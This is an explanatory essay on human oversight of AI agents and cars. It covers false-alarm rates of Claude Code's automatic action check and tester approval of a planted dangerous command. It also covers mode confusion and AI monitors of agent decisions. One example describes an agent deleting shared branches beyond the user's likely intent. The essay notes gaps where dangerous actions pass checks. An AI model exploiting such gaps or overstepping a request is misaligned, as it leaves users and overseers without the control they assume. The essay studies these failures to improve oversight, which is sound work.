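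Designers can reduce false warnings by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off for an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent. A quick first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. If one action in 100 were dangerous, adding the second check would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 10% to 68%. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, only 17% of alarms would be correct even with both checks.

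The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents but had only 52 real dangerous actions on which to measure misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Most false alarms from this check never reach the user. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, and it turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false takeover request always takes the driver's attention, whereas an agent can handle many false alarms by making one more attempt.

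### What waiting solves

Usually nothing changes while an AI agent waits for an answer, so the user can finish a phone call before responding. The designer doesn't have to predict how quickly the user will respond, because a slow response only delays the work, whereas in a car it could cause a crash.

The user still has to understand what is going on. A driver can see much of the relevant information through the windscreen, but an agent's user has to recall the original request and find out what the agent has done since and why it stopped. The longer the agent has worked alone, the more there is to catch up on. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Most users will still remember their request after 45 seconds, but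 after 45 minutes the agent may have changed dozens of files for reasons they have never seen.

A user can click "approve" on an AI agent's request in a second without reading it, which puts them in much the same position as a driver who has grabbed the wheel without looking at the road.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use their time well when nothing hurries them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, moving on once the supplied checks had passed and they were satisfied. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

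Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller. Still, many participants who missed the defect evidently stopped while they had time left. In 79% of the failures that had a rating, participants put their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

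Having time to test is of limited use to people who don't know what to test. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they never produced any evidence that could have exposed it. They could have found the billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance came to zero.

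The 39% figure isn't a general rate, because the tasks were small, the defects were planted, and the share of participants who succeeded ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports matching behaviour among developers, some of whom take passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A request for attention should therefore help users rebuild their understanding by giving the original goal, what has changed, what the tests did not cover and what the user has to decide. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest similar support but have not tested it.

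### Irreversible actions and a world that moves on

An agent can wait as long for approval before emailing a customer as before editing a file, because an action that nobody can undo isn't more urgent for that reason. But the approval is then the last chance to catch a mistake, so the agent has to ask before it acts, and the user has to understand the request.

Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt showing the raw command might not make this difference obvious, even though the user could take as long as they wanted to read it. A prompt with the words "This will delete 14 branches that your colleagues can also see" would make it obvious.

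Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Anthropic's own model classified each action separately, so it could miss a series of small changes that are easy to undo individually but not together. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version can undo many mistakes. The irreversible share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or correspondence.

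Waiting for the user's answer fails when the situation changes in the meantime. The same sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency and agents that watched for urgent business messages, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If a trading agent asks for permission at midnight and its user wakes at seven, the price will have changed. Delay can also make an approval misleading. If an agent finds a train ticket for €60 in the morning and the fare rises to €95 before the user approves the purchase that afternoon, the user has not agreed to pay the higher fare.

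Like takeovers in cars, these tasks have a time budget, though it is measured in minutes or hours. A user who usually answers within ten minutes may sometimes take all night, so designers again can't plan around the average. They can have the agent ask the user for conditions in advance ("buy it if it costs less than €70 before six o'clock") and agree on a safe fallback if nobody answers. For a failing website, this might be switching to a backup server, which the user can reverse later. The agent should also check that the facts in its request are still true before it acts on a late approval.

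### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

An agent that asks before every action is the extreme case of a sensitive alarm. It flags every action, right or wrong, so if one action in 100 is wrong, 99% of its prompts are false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people spot the rare wrong action.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

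The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more they see it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Tiredness could also explain the fall.

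Habituation also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might prevent the later decline, but it wouldn't explain to users what a command does or give them a reason to care.

The testers had little reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A programmer who could lose years of work would probably catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The company also had an interest in this result, since it sells the product and published the result when it replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check. The finding that people review prompts badly is credible, especially alongside the independent programming study, but 13.6% is not a reliable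 estimate for people at work.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approvals don't make people behave safely, but he points out that the check still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

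### Which requests people take seriously

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. The company sees the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex. The 3% alone doesn't prove this, because if only 1% of commands were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. Plans also leave more room for disagreement, since a user may prefer a different design even when the plan is safe.

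Even so, the gap suggests that it is better to ask users to approve a plan than individual actions. The plan comes before the work starts, describes the aim in ordinary language and gives the user something to change. A user asked to approve one shell command out of 80 has to work out what it contributes to the whole job. Dhanorkar likewise found that developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agents, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards.

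Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 also show experienced users moving away from approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

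Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but without approval stops, each turn probably lasts longer and offers more opportunities to interrupt, so the interruption rate per turn could rise even if users weren't watching more closely. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product. The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed.

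Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which the agent could sometimes have asked for. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

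A user can't click through a question such as "Should old customers keep their discount?" the way they can click through "Allow this command?", because the agent needs information that only the user has. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude Code's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The percentages are also approximate, because Anthropic used its own model to sort the stops and interruptions into these categories.

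### Watching an agent use a website

If prompts become routine, users could instead watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 mock websites. Each site had one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. Each participant used eight of the sites alone. For the other eight, they supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types on websites. They could pause the recording, let it play to approve what the agent was doing, or skip the rest to reject it.

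Tang and colleagues state that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no difference in four where everyone succeeded either way, and a worse result in two. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points.

Much of this success may be due to the agent. When Operator worked alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided the trap in 11 of the tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. On those 11 tasks, supervisors avoided the trap 98% of the time on average, compared with 90% for people working alone, but they only had to let the agent continue. The five tasks where Operator had asked for confirmation are a better test of human judgment, and on those supervisors avoided the trap 54% of the time, compared with 33%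 for people working alone.

Participants almost always examined and confirmed the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. This is some evidence that people take requests seriously when they get only a few in an hour-long session, which is very different from getting 50 permission prompts. But the researchers give no count, and the 54% shows that people can look at a request and still miss the problem. Some participants also avoided manipulation by ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. The study counted this as a success, but at home they would be left without what they wanted to buy.

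Participants also took in less while supervising the agent, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Participants noticed fewer dark patterns than when working alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the panel with the agent's written plan and the panel with its actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants wanted the agent to handle routine steps but to pause for purchases and for choices between several reasonable options, ideally with a short list to choose from.

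### Asking only when the user is likely to be wrong

Drivers disliked having to monitor Kunze's heartbeat display, and people supervising agents face a similar burden. A system could reduce it by showing no cue when the user already judges its reliability correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a program designed to do this. In an earlier experiment they cite, people kept relying too much on a system despite a permanent reliability indicator, until an extra signal drew their attention to the problem.

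The program estimates the chance that the user will hand the next task to the AI, with and without a confidence cue. It compares both estimates with the AI's chance of success and shows the cue if it would bring the user's reliance sufficiently closer to that chance. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The program predicted a 35% chance that the user would rely on the AI without the cue and a 66% chance with it. The cue would cut the gap from 50 points to about 20, so the program showed it, and the user correctly chose the AI.

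The researchers tested the method with 52 online workers, who each saw 60 images of distorted letters and numbers and decided whether to read each one or leave it to the AI. People's choices stayed about equally good as the number of cues fell if the program chose which cues to show, but got worse if cues were left out at random. The random group came from an earlier round of data collection, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

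The method depends on predicting users correctly, which the program could do about 82% of the time at best. In one case, it predicted a 96% probability that a user would rely on the AI, so it showed no extra information, although the user had just seen the AI fail several times. The user did the task alone when the AI would have got it right. The opposite error could let a user approve something harmful. The program also learned from 151 people repeating one task, whereas an agent's user may ask for a spreadsheet and then a holiday booking. For now, the method is better suited to deciding when to show extra information than to deciding when an agent may take an irreversible action without asking the user first.

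### Which requests deserve an interruption, and how often

An agent should interrupt the user before taking an action that the user could not undo, that would affect other people, or that would spend more money than agreed. It should also interrupt when it needs information that only the user has, if a wrong guess would waste much of the work that follows. If a delay would cause problems, the agent should give the deadline and explain what will happen if the user doesn't answer. Before starting a long task, it should ask the user to approve its plan, while changing direction is still easy.

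An AI agent should interrupt its user about a suspected error only if such warnings are right often enough, given the harm the error could do. A warning that is right 15% of the time is worth reading if the agent may be about to wipe a customer database, but not if it may have chosen a clumsy variable name. The user can review routine, reversible steps at the end, when the agent should list what it has not tested.

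None of these studies establishes how many interruptions people can handle, but the available figures suggest the right order of magnitude. If an agent takes 500 actions in an afternoon and 0.8% are irreversible, it would need to ask the user about four of them. Adding a plan to approve and a few questions would bring the total to perhaps ten requests instead of 500. That is well below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing, and closer to the occasional confirmations that Operator's supervisors examined.

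Even ten requests may be too many if they all look alike and the answer is always yes. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that alertness fades after a single success. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This effect may not be real, because the latter group had only six people and, across all tasks, a visible failure made no difference to later detection.

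A low rejection rate doesn't prove that a prompt is unnecessary, because users may be approving harmful actions without reading them. Occasional harmless test prompts with planted errors, like the ones in Anthropic's experiment, would show whether users are checking what they approve. If users catch the planted errors but almost never find a real one, the team can probably show that prompt less often. If they miss the planted errors, the prompt isn't protecting them, and the team needs to rewrite it or replace it with another safeguard.

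## Knowing what the system is doing and who is in charge

An approval prompt protects a user only if the agent must get approval before acting. If a setting has changed to let the agent act alone and the user doesn't realize it, they will wait for a prompt that never appears. A user can make this mistake about the agent's mode even if they are attentive and judge its reliability correctly.

### Mode awareness, from cockpits to cars

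Airline pilots had this problem before drivers did. An airliner's flight computer has several modes for climbing, descending and approaching a runway, and it can switch between them without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, point out that this flexibility requires the person in charge to know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation, and keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it.

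Without mode awareness, people fall into mode confusion, which *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes as a mismatch between what the system does and what the user thinks it does. Mode confusion becomes a mode error when the user acts in a way that suits the mode they have in mind but not the actual one. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that cruise control is on may leave the braking to the car as a queue forms ahead.

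Drivers can also know which mode is on without knowing what it requires of them. Kim and colleagues count this as mode confusion too, as when a driver knows that Level 2 is on but not that it needs constant supervision. A light showing the mode's name therefore solves only part of the problem.

### What drivers get wrong on the road

To observe these mistakes in traffic, Kim and colleagues had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a city highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and what appeared to be Level 3, in which a hidden driver steered from the back seat. Participants had to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2 but could let go and do other things in Level 3.

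Three of the 16 participants accidentally switched Level 2 off, six times in total, by braking or holding down the accelerator. They eventually saw on the screen that it was off, but they didn't understand why, and they did it again. The controls may have added to the confusion, because the brake pedal switched off Level 2, but in Level 3 participants were told not to touch the brake and to use two buttons on the steering wheel instead.

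Five participants took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. Some may have mistaken it for Level 3, but Kim and colleagues also consider that they may have misunderstood the instructions or been testing the car. In two of the 11 instances, the hands hovered beside the wheel, which looks more like a test. Cameras can't show what people believed, so some of the five may have known which mode was on.

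After a takeover request, the car always returned to manual driving. Three participants were unsure which mode the car was in after their first request, and two had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. If a driver acts on that expectation, nobody is steering or braking.

Participants also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available. (The number of drivers who did this is four in the paper's text but 15 in its table.) Every participant used two instrument displays, one after the other, and 16 of the attempts happened with the same display. Kim and colleagues attribute this to trial and error, because both displays gave similar information. But participants used the displays in different orders, so learning should have affected both about equally, and the display itself may have mattered.

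These counts come from 16 newcomers with an experimenter in the passenger seat, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are. Other on-road studies report them too. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), 21 people drove a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many switched the automation off by accident, and some then believed it was still on when they were responsible for the driving. The study attributes this partly to insufficient cues about the mode. Kim and colleagues add that drivers in the study often noticed the change from the car's speed rather than the display, and that they missed an accidental switch-off even when a sound accompanied the visual signal.

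Some drivers make the opposite mistake and think a level of automation is off when it is on (Novakazi et al., 2025). This is usually less dangerous, since people who think they are driving keep watching the road. More modes seem to make confusion more likely. In a comparison by Feldhütter and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when it offered only Level 2.

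Experience does not remove the problem entirely. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned their cars for at least six months, 12 of whom had Teslas. Some still switched the system off by accident because decades of driving had taught them to touch the brake in a bend. One had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show he was there, but if he flinched and gripped it, he took control: "it's yours. Oh, I didn't want it." Drivers can only describe the switch-offs they noticed, so the interviews cannot show how often anyone kept driving without realizing the system was off.

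When the car gave no reason for its behaviour, these drivers made one up. One thought the system stopped working on empty roads in Montana because it needed other cars as input. Another thought too many pedestrians and vehicles overwhelmed it. A driver with the wrong explanation will misjudge where the system will next switch off.

Some owners do not know which driving automation functions their cars have. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment, according to a published catalogue. 17.1% believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% believed that it lacked lane keeping. Because the survey covered only cars with both functions, it could not detect the riskier mistake of relying on a function the car lacks.

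### Why a confidence display does not correct the mistake

A reliability indicator shows how well the automation would cope with the road ahead, but a driver whose braking has just switched off the automation needs to know that the car is no longer steering itself. If the panel still shows good conditions for automation, that correct reading makes matters worse by reassuring someone who should be holding the wheel. A designer could blank the reading whenever the automation is off, but people easily overlook something that has disappeared.

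A confidence reading also doesn't show who has to deal with a failure. Suppose a Level 2 system and a Level 3 system each handle 99.9% of the situations they meet. An indicator would show the same high figure for both. In the remaining 0.1%, the Level 3 system is supposed to warn the driver and keep driving for a few seconds, while the Level 2 system may fail without warning. Drivers who are mistaken about which mode they are in will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the figure, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

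Low readings can still help. Kunze's heartbeat display got drivers to look up in thick fog, and it might do the same for a driver who wrongly believed the car needed no supervision. But it wouldn't get that driver to look up in clear weather, when the reading is reassuring.

The same applies to an assistant that writes emails. Suppose a user asks for ten replies to customers, and the assistant correctly puts "95%" on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reply is wrong is

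1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The user accepts this because they plan to read the drafts before sending them. If the assistant is in a mode that sends each reply as soon as it is ready, that plan fails, however accurate the percentages are.

### What an assistant's user may misjudge

Users of a chatbot can be wrong about where an answer came from, because the wording may be the same whether the model answered from memory or searched the web. An answer from memory leaves out anything that happened after the model's training, while an answer from a search depends on the pages the model finds. In Biswas and Lin's records, answers often appealed to research without giving a link, so a phrase such as "studies show" doesn't mean that the assistant has looked anything up. A line under the answer could make the source clear, with either "No web search" or a list of the pages the assistant opened.

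Users may also not know which model answered, for instance after an update or when a service switches to a cheaper model. They would then interpret the new model's "90%" by how often the old model's "90%" answers were correct, though the new model's may be correct less often.

Users of AI agents can misjudge what the agent may do without asking. They are most at risk when they underestimate this, because the agent will go ahead when they expect it to ask first, whereas drivers are most at risk when they overestimate what the automation is doing, because then nobody steers. In both cases, actions lack the supervision that the user assumes they have.

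Finally, users may not know what an agent has already done. Suppose someone stops an agent halfway through sending 20 invitations. If they think none have gone out and start again, some guests will get two. If they think all have gone out, some guests will get none. A message such as "11 of 20 invitations sent" would prevent both mistakes, while "Stopped" would be accurate but wouldn't show how many had gone out.

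Drivers can get some of this information without a display. For example, they can tell that cruise control is off when the car fails to slow down. An agent often acts out of sight, so its user depends much more on what the screen shows.

### Who reviews an action in Claude Code

The mode in Claude Code, a programming agent, can change in many ways. In manual mode, the user approves each action unless their saved rules already allow it. In auto mode, an automatic check reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026. An update dated October 22 announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, which many non-programmers use.

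The August change affected people differently. Those who had never chosen a default got a notice in the program, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had chosen another default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Nothing changed for people with a pinned setting, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to opt in. The same person could therefore find that Claude Code asked for approval at work but not at home.

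The user can also change the mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, and the program returns to manual approval by itself if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This automatic return is probably rare. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, and the return requires at least three. Most users will have had little practice with it when it happens.

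A car designer who applied UN Regulation 171's rules on informing the driver to Claude Code might ask for the following:

| Change | Who reviews actions afterwards | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes auto mode the default | The automatic check | The agent no longer asks before each action, what it may now do, and how to switch back |
| The user presses Shift and Tab | Depends on the new mode | What the new mode allows, with a signal clear enough to reveal an accidental press |
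| Repeated blocks return the program to manual approval | The user | What the agent was trying to do, why the check blocked it, and whether automatic review will resume |
| The user leaves auto mode for manual approval | The user, except for commands that saved rules allow | Which saved rules now apply again |

All of these changes also need an indicator that stays on the screen. A notice only reaches someone who is there when it appears, and a person who comes back after three weeks should be able to see the current mode without having to remember the notice. Anthropic's announcement describes the notices but not what the screen shows after an automatic return, so the table lists requirements rather than faults.

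Saved rules are the hardest part to follow. A user can write a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because they would let commands skip the check. The rules stay in the settings file, however, and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to supervise more closely may therefore get less supervision, because Python commands would then run with neither a check nor a prompt.

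Anthropic does not specify whether an automatic return to manual approval also restores these rules. If it does, an agent could be allowed to do more just after the check had blocked it three times. This could affect many people, because by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. A car designer would want the screen to show "Python commands will run without asking", not just "Manual mode".

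Users have a reason to know which mode the agent is in, even if the new mode is safer. The automatic check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, so a user who missed the change might be better protected than before. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who expect the agent to ask first will not know that they have to arrange that review.

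### Progress updates during a short task

Mode displays show what an agent is allowed to do, but users also need to know what it is doing at the moment. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What are you doing?*, using an in-car voice assistant rather than driving automation. They had 45 employees of a car company sit in a full-size car mock-up and give the assistant multi-step tasks. In one task, it had to find a contact, get his address from an email, check the battery and plan a route with a charging stop.

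Every participant tried two versions. One confirmed the request with a click and the words "I am planning" on the screen, then stayed silent until it had the full answer. The other reported a step or a result every five seconds, in speech and on the screen. Both took 26 seconds for the shorter task and 45 for the longer one. During half the tasks, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

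The version with updates felt faster to participants, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and they trusted it slightly more, by about 0.3 points on another seven-point scale. Workload ratings fell by about four points out of 100, mainly because participants were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the frequent messages to increase workload. One participant explained that the silent version gave the same information but that "a complete dump is harder to absorb".

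The study doesn't show that updates are safe while driving, because it measured participants' ratings, not how well they kept in lane, and even the lane-keeping task did not significantly raise workload ratings. It also had no version that only repeated "working on it", so some of the benefit may come from hearing anything at all during the wait.

More important for mode awareness, the experiment did not test whether participants knew what the assistant was doing. Its replies were scripted, and there was no wrong step to catch. In real use, a driver who meant another Mr Bergheim could stop the assistant early after hearing "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" at ten seconds. The silent version would not mention the name until 33 seconds. This is a good reason to include results in updates, but the experiment measured how participants felt about the updates, not how many mistakes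 they caught. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the assistant deserves it.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted detailed updates at first, shorter ones once the assistant had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky requests. Kirmayr and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. The research on cars suggests that people watch reliable automation less, so an assistant that also reports less as people come to trust it could make a rare mistake harder to notice. Shortening the report of a routine step seems safe, but the assistant should still say who it is about to email.

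### Waits too short to leave and too long to watch

Many agents take a few minutes over a task, long enough for the user's attention to wander. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and one often missed the moment it finished, even while watching for it. Showing users everything an agent does is therefore a poor way to tell them what state it is in.

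Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without mentioning them, and ideas the user might explore. In a test with 16 people who built a web application or made a video, participants switched away less with Sidecar and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. Some noticed choices their instructions had left open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

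Sidecar cannot change the work, so participants felt free to try out half-formed ideas in it. This builds mode awareness into the design, because users do not have to remember whether a remark in the side chat will set off an action. Sidecar also increased mental workload, especially when its suggestions got too far ahead of what the agent was doing. The test compared Sidecar with no support at all, so it does not establish how much of the benefit came from the list of decisions and how much from having something relevant to do.

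### Returning to a task that has moved on

During longer tasks, the user will be doing something else and will need to understand the situation when they return. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's interface should suit people who look at it for a few seconds at a time. Its prototype shows each task's status and main control in a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if it needs nothing from the user, but a question from the agent stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

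Jin and colleagues argue that a blocked task or an unavailable action should be obvious even to someone who did not see the change. In Kunze's simulator, drivers easily missed a red flash that lasted half a second, and a lasting display of the new state would avoid this. Jin and colleagues also propose that the interface should show when the agent cannot establish the current state. "Payment status unknown" is much safer than "Payment failed" if the first attempt may have gone through. They give reasons for their proposals and built a working prototype, but they report no tests with users.

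A clear status can still leave out what matters most to the user. For example, an agent may correctly report that it has finished an analysis without mentioning that it dropped every incomplete record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, address this with a second AI model, a monitor, that looks for decisions the user should check and points to the evidence for each. Their method first sorts the record of the agent's work into related activities, linked to the original messages and files, so that the monitor does not have to search through everything.

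The researchers tested eight models as monitors on software projects. In one test, they had changed how programs behaved in ways that the existing checks did not catch, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the instructions required an exact match. In another, the monitor saw a real session up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision that prompted the objection. Sorting the evidence improved most models' results, but on the real sessions no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures.

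A list from such a monitor would therefore leave out many decisions, and a user who thought it was complete could be worse off than one who knew that nobody had checked. The real sessions also cover only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so they cannot show how well a monitor finds those everybody missed, though the planted changes partly fill this gap. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which the method helped people review an agent's work, but these are illustrations, not a controlled comparison.

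Experimenters could test all these designs more directly with surprise questions, like those about traffic in Kunze's heartbeat experiment. They could interrupt an agent's user and ask what the agent has already changed, what it will do next, and whether it will ask first. The answers would show whether the display had given users an accurate picture, which their ratings of speed, trust and involvement cannot show.

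## What users want from the system and when checking is worth it

A user who knows exactly what an agent has done and how likely it is to have made a mistake still has to decide whether to look for one. Checking takes time, and the fourth condition for a useful display is that acting on it is worth the effort. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies far more among an assistant's users than among drivers. The harm may range from none, for a mistake in a joke, to a great deal, for one in a diagnosis.

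### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking, with *L* and *c* in the same unit, such as minutes. A user who doesn't check loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. A user who checks pays *c* every time but loses nothing more, provided that the check always finds the error. Checking is therefore worth it when

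(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

*L* includes only what catching the error would save. If the user would spend ten minutes repairing the answer either way, those minutes don't count.

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure where to find a setting in a program. A wrong answer would waste five minutes, and looking up the setting in the manual would take three. The average loss without a check is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, so the user should try the answer without checking. Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure of a formula on which the user will build ten hours of work. The average loss without a check is 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes, so a 15-minute test is worthwhile.

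The rule also gives the confidence below which a check pays:

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

This threshold is 40% for the setting and 97.5% for the formula. A display that shows every answer below 80% in amber is wrong for both users. It marks answers between 40% and 80% for the person looking for the setting, who would waste time checking them, and leaves answers between 80% and 97.5% unmarked for the person with the formula, who should check them. Moving the cutoff to suit one user makes the display worse for the other.

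The accuracy of the displayed confidence also matters most for users near the threshold where checking becomes worthwhile. If answers marked "90%" are right only 70% of the time, neither of the two users above should act differently, because their average losses become 1.5 and 180 minutes. But for a user who loses 20 minutes to an error and needs three minutes to check, the average loss rises from two minutes to six. If that user believes the label, they will skip a check that would save them time on average.

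An assistant can't always infer the stakes from the question. A novelist and a parent may both ask for the dose of the same medicine. One solution is for the user to state how sure the assistant must be, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose for tests of language models. Their instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

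*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty by the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

An assistant might instead learn from experience how much caution each user wants. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four simulated users, modelled on television characters, over 99 sessions each. Preferences such as when to ask for confirmation often differed between work and personal life, and some changed after a mishap. Assistants that searched stored records of past sessions chose the right behaviour no more often than assistants without a memory. Assistants that kept notes in files did better, but they also applied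 preferences where they didn't belong. Simulated users may be easier or harder to understand than real ones, but the results give little reason to let an assistant guess how much is at stake.

### Checks that miss errors and errors that spread

Few checks find everything. If a check finds a share *d* of the errors, it is worth making when

*d* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

A test that finds half of the errors in the formula saves 30 minutes on average, so it is still worth the 15 minutes it takes. The threshold, however, falls from 97.5% to 95%. Out of 100 answers with a 10% chance of error, 90 are right and pass, five are wrong but pass, and five are wrong and fail. The chance of an error after a pass is therefore 5/95, or about 5%, which is still an average loss of 32 minutes. A different kind of test might be worth adding, but repeating the same one would miss the same errors.

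Finding half of the errors is realistic. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave people recommendations that broke one of three requirements listed beside the answer. People who had simply received the recommendation said they had noticed the error in 50% of cases. They said this after the researchers had pointed the error out, so the true share may be lower. In 38% of cases, they had named the error when asking for changes.

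An agent's errors can also take longer to fix the longer they go unnoticed, because later steps build on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for scheduling checks that accounts for this. At each check, the user reviews the latest result and confirms it if it is right. If it is wrong, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, looks for the first error after it and corrects that error, and the agent redoes the steps that follow. The method calculates the total expected time for each possible schedule and picks the fastest.

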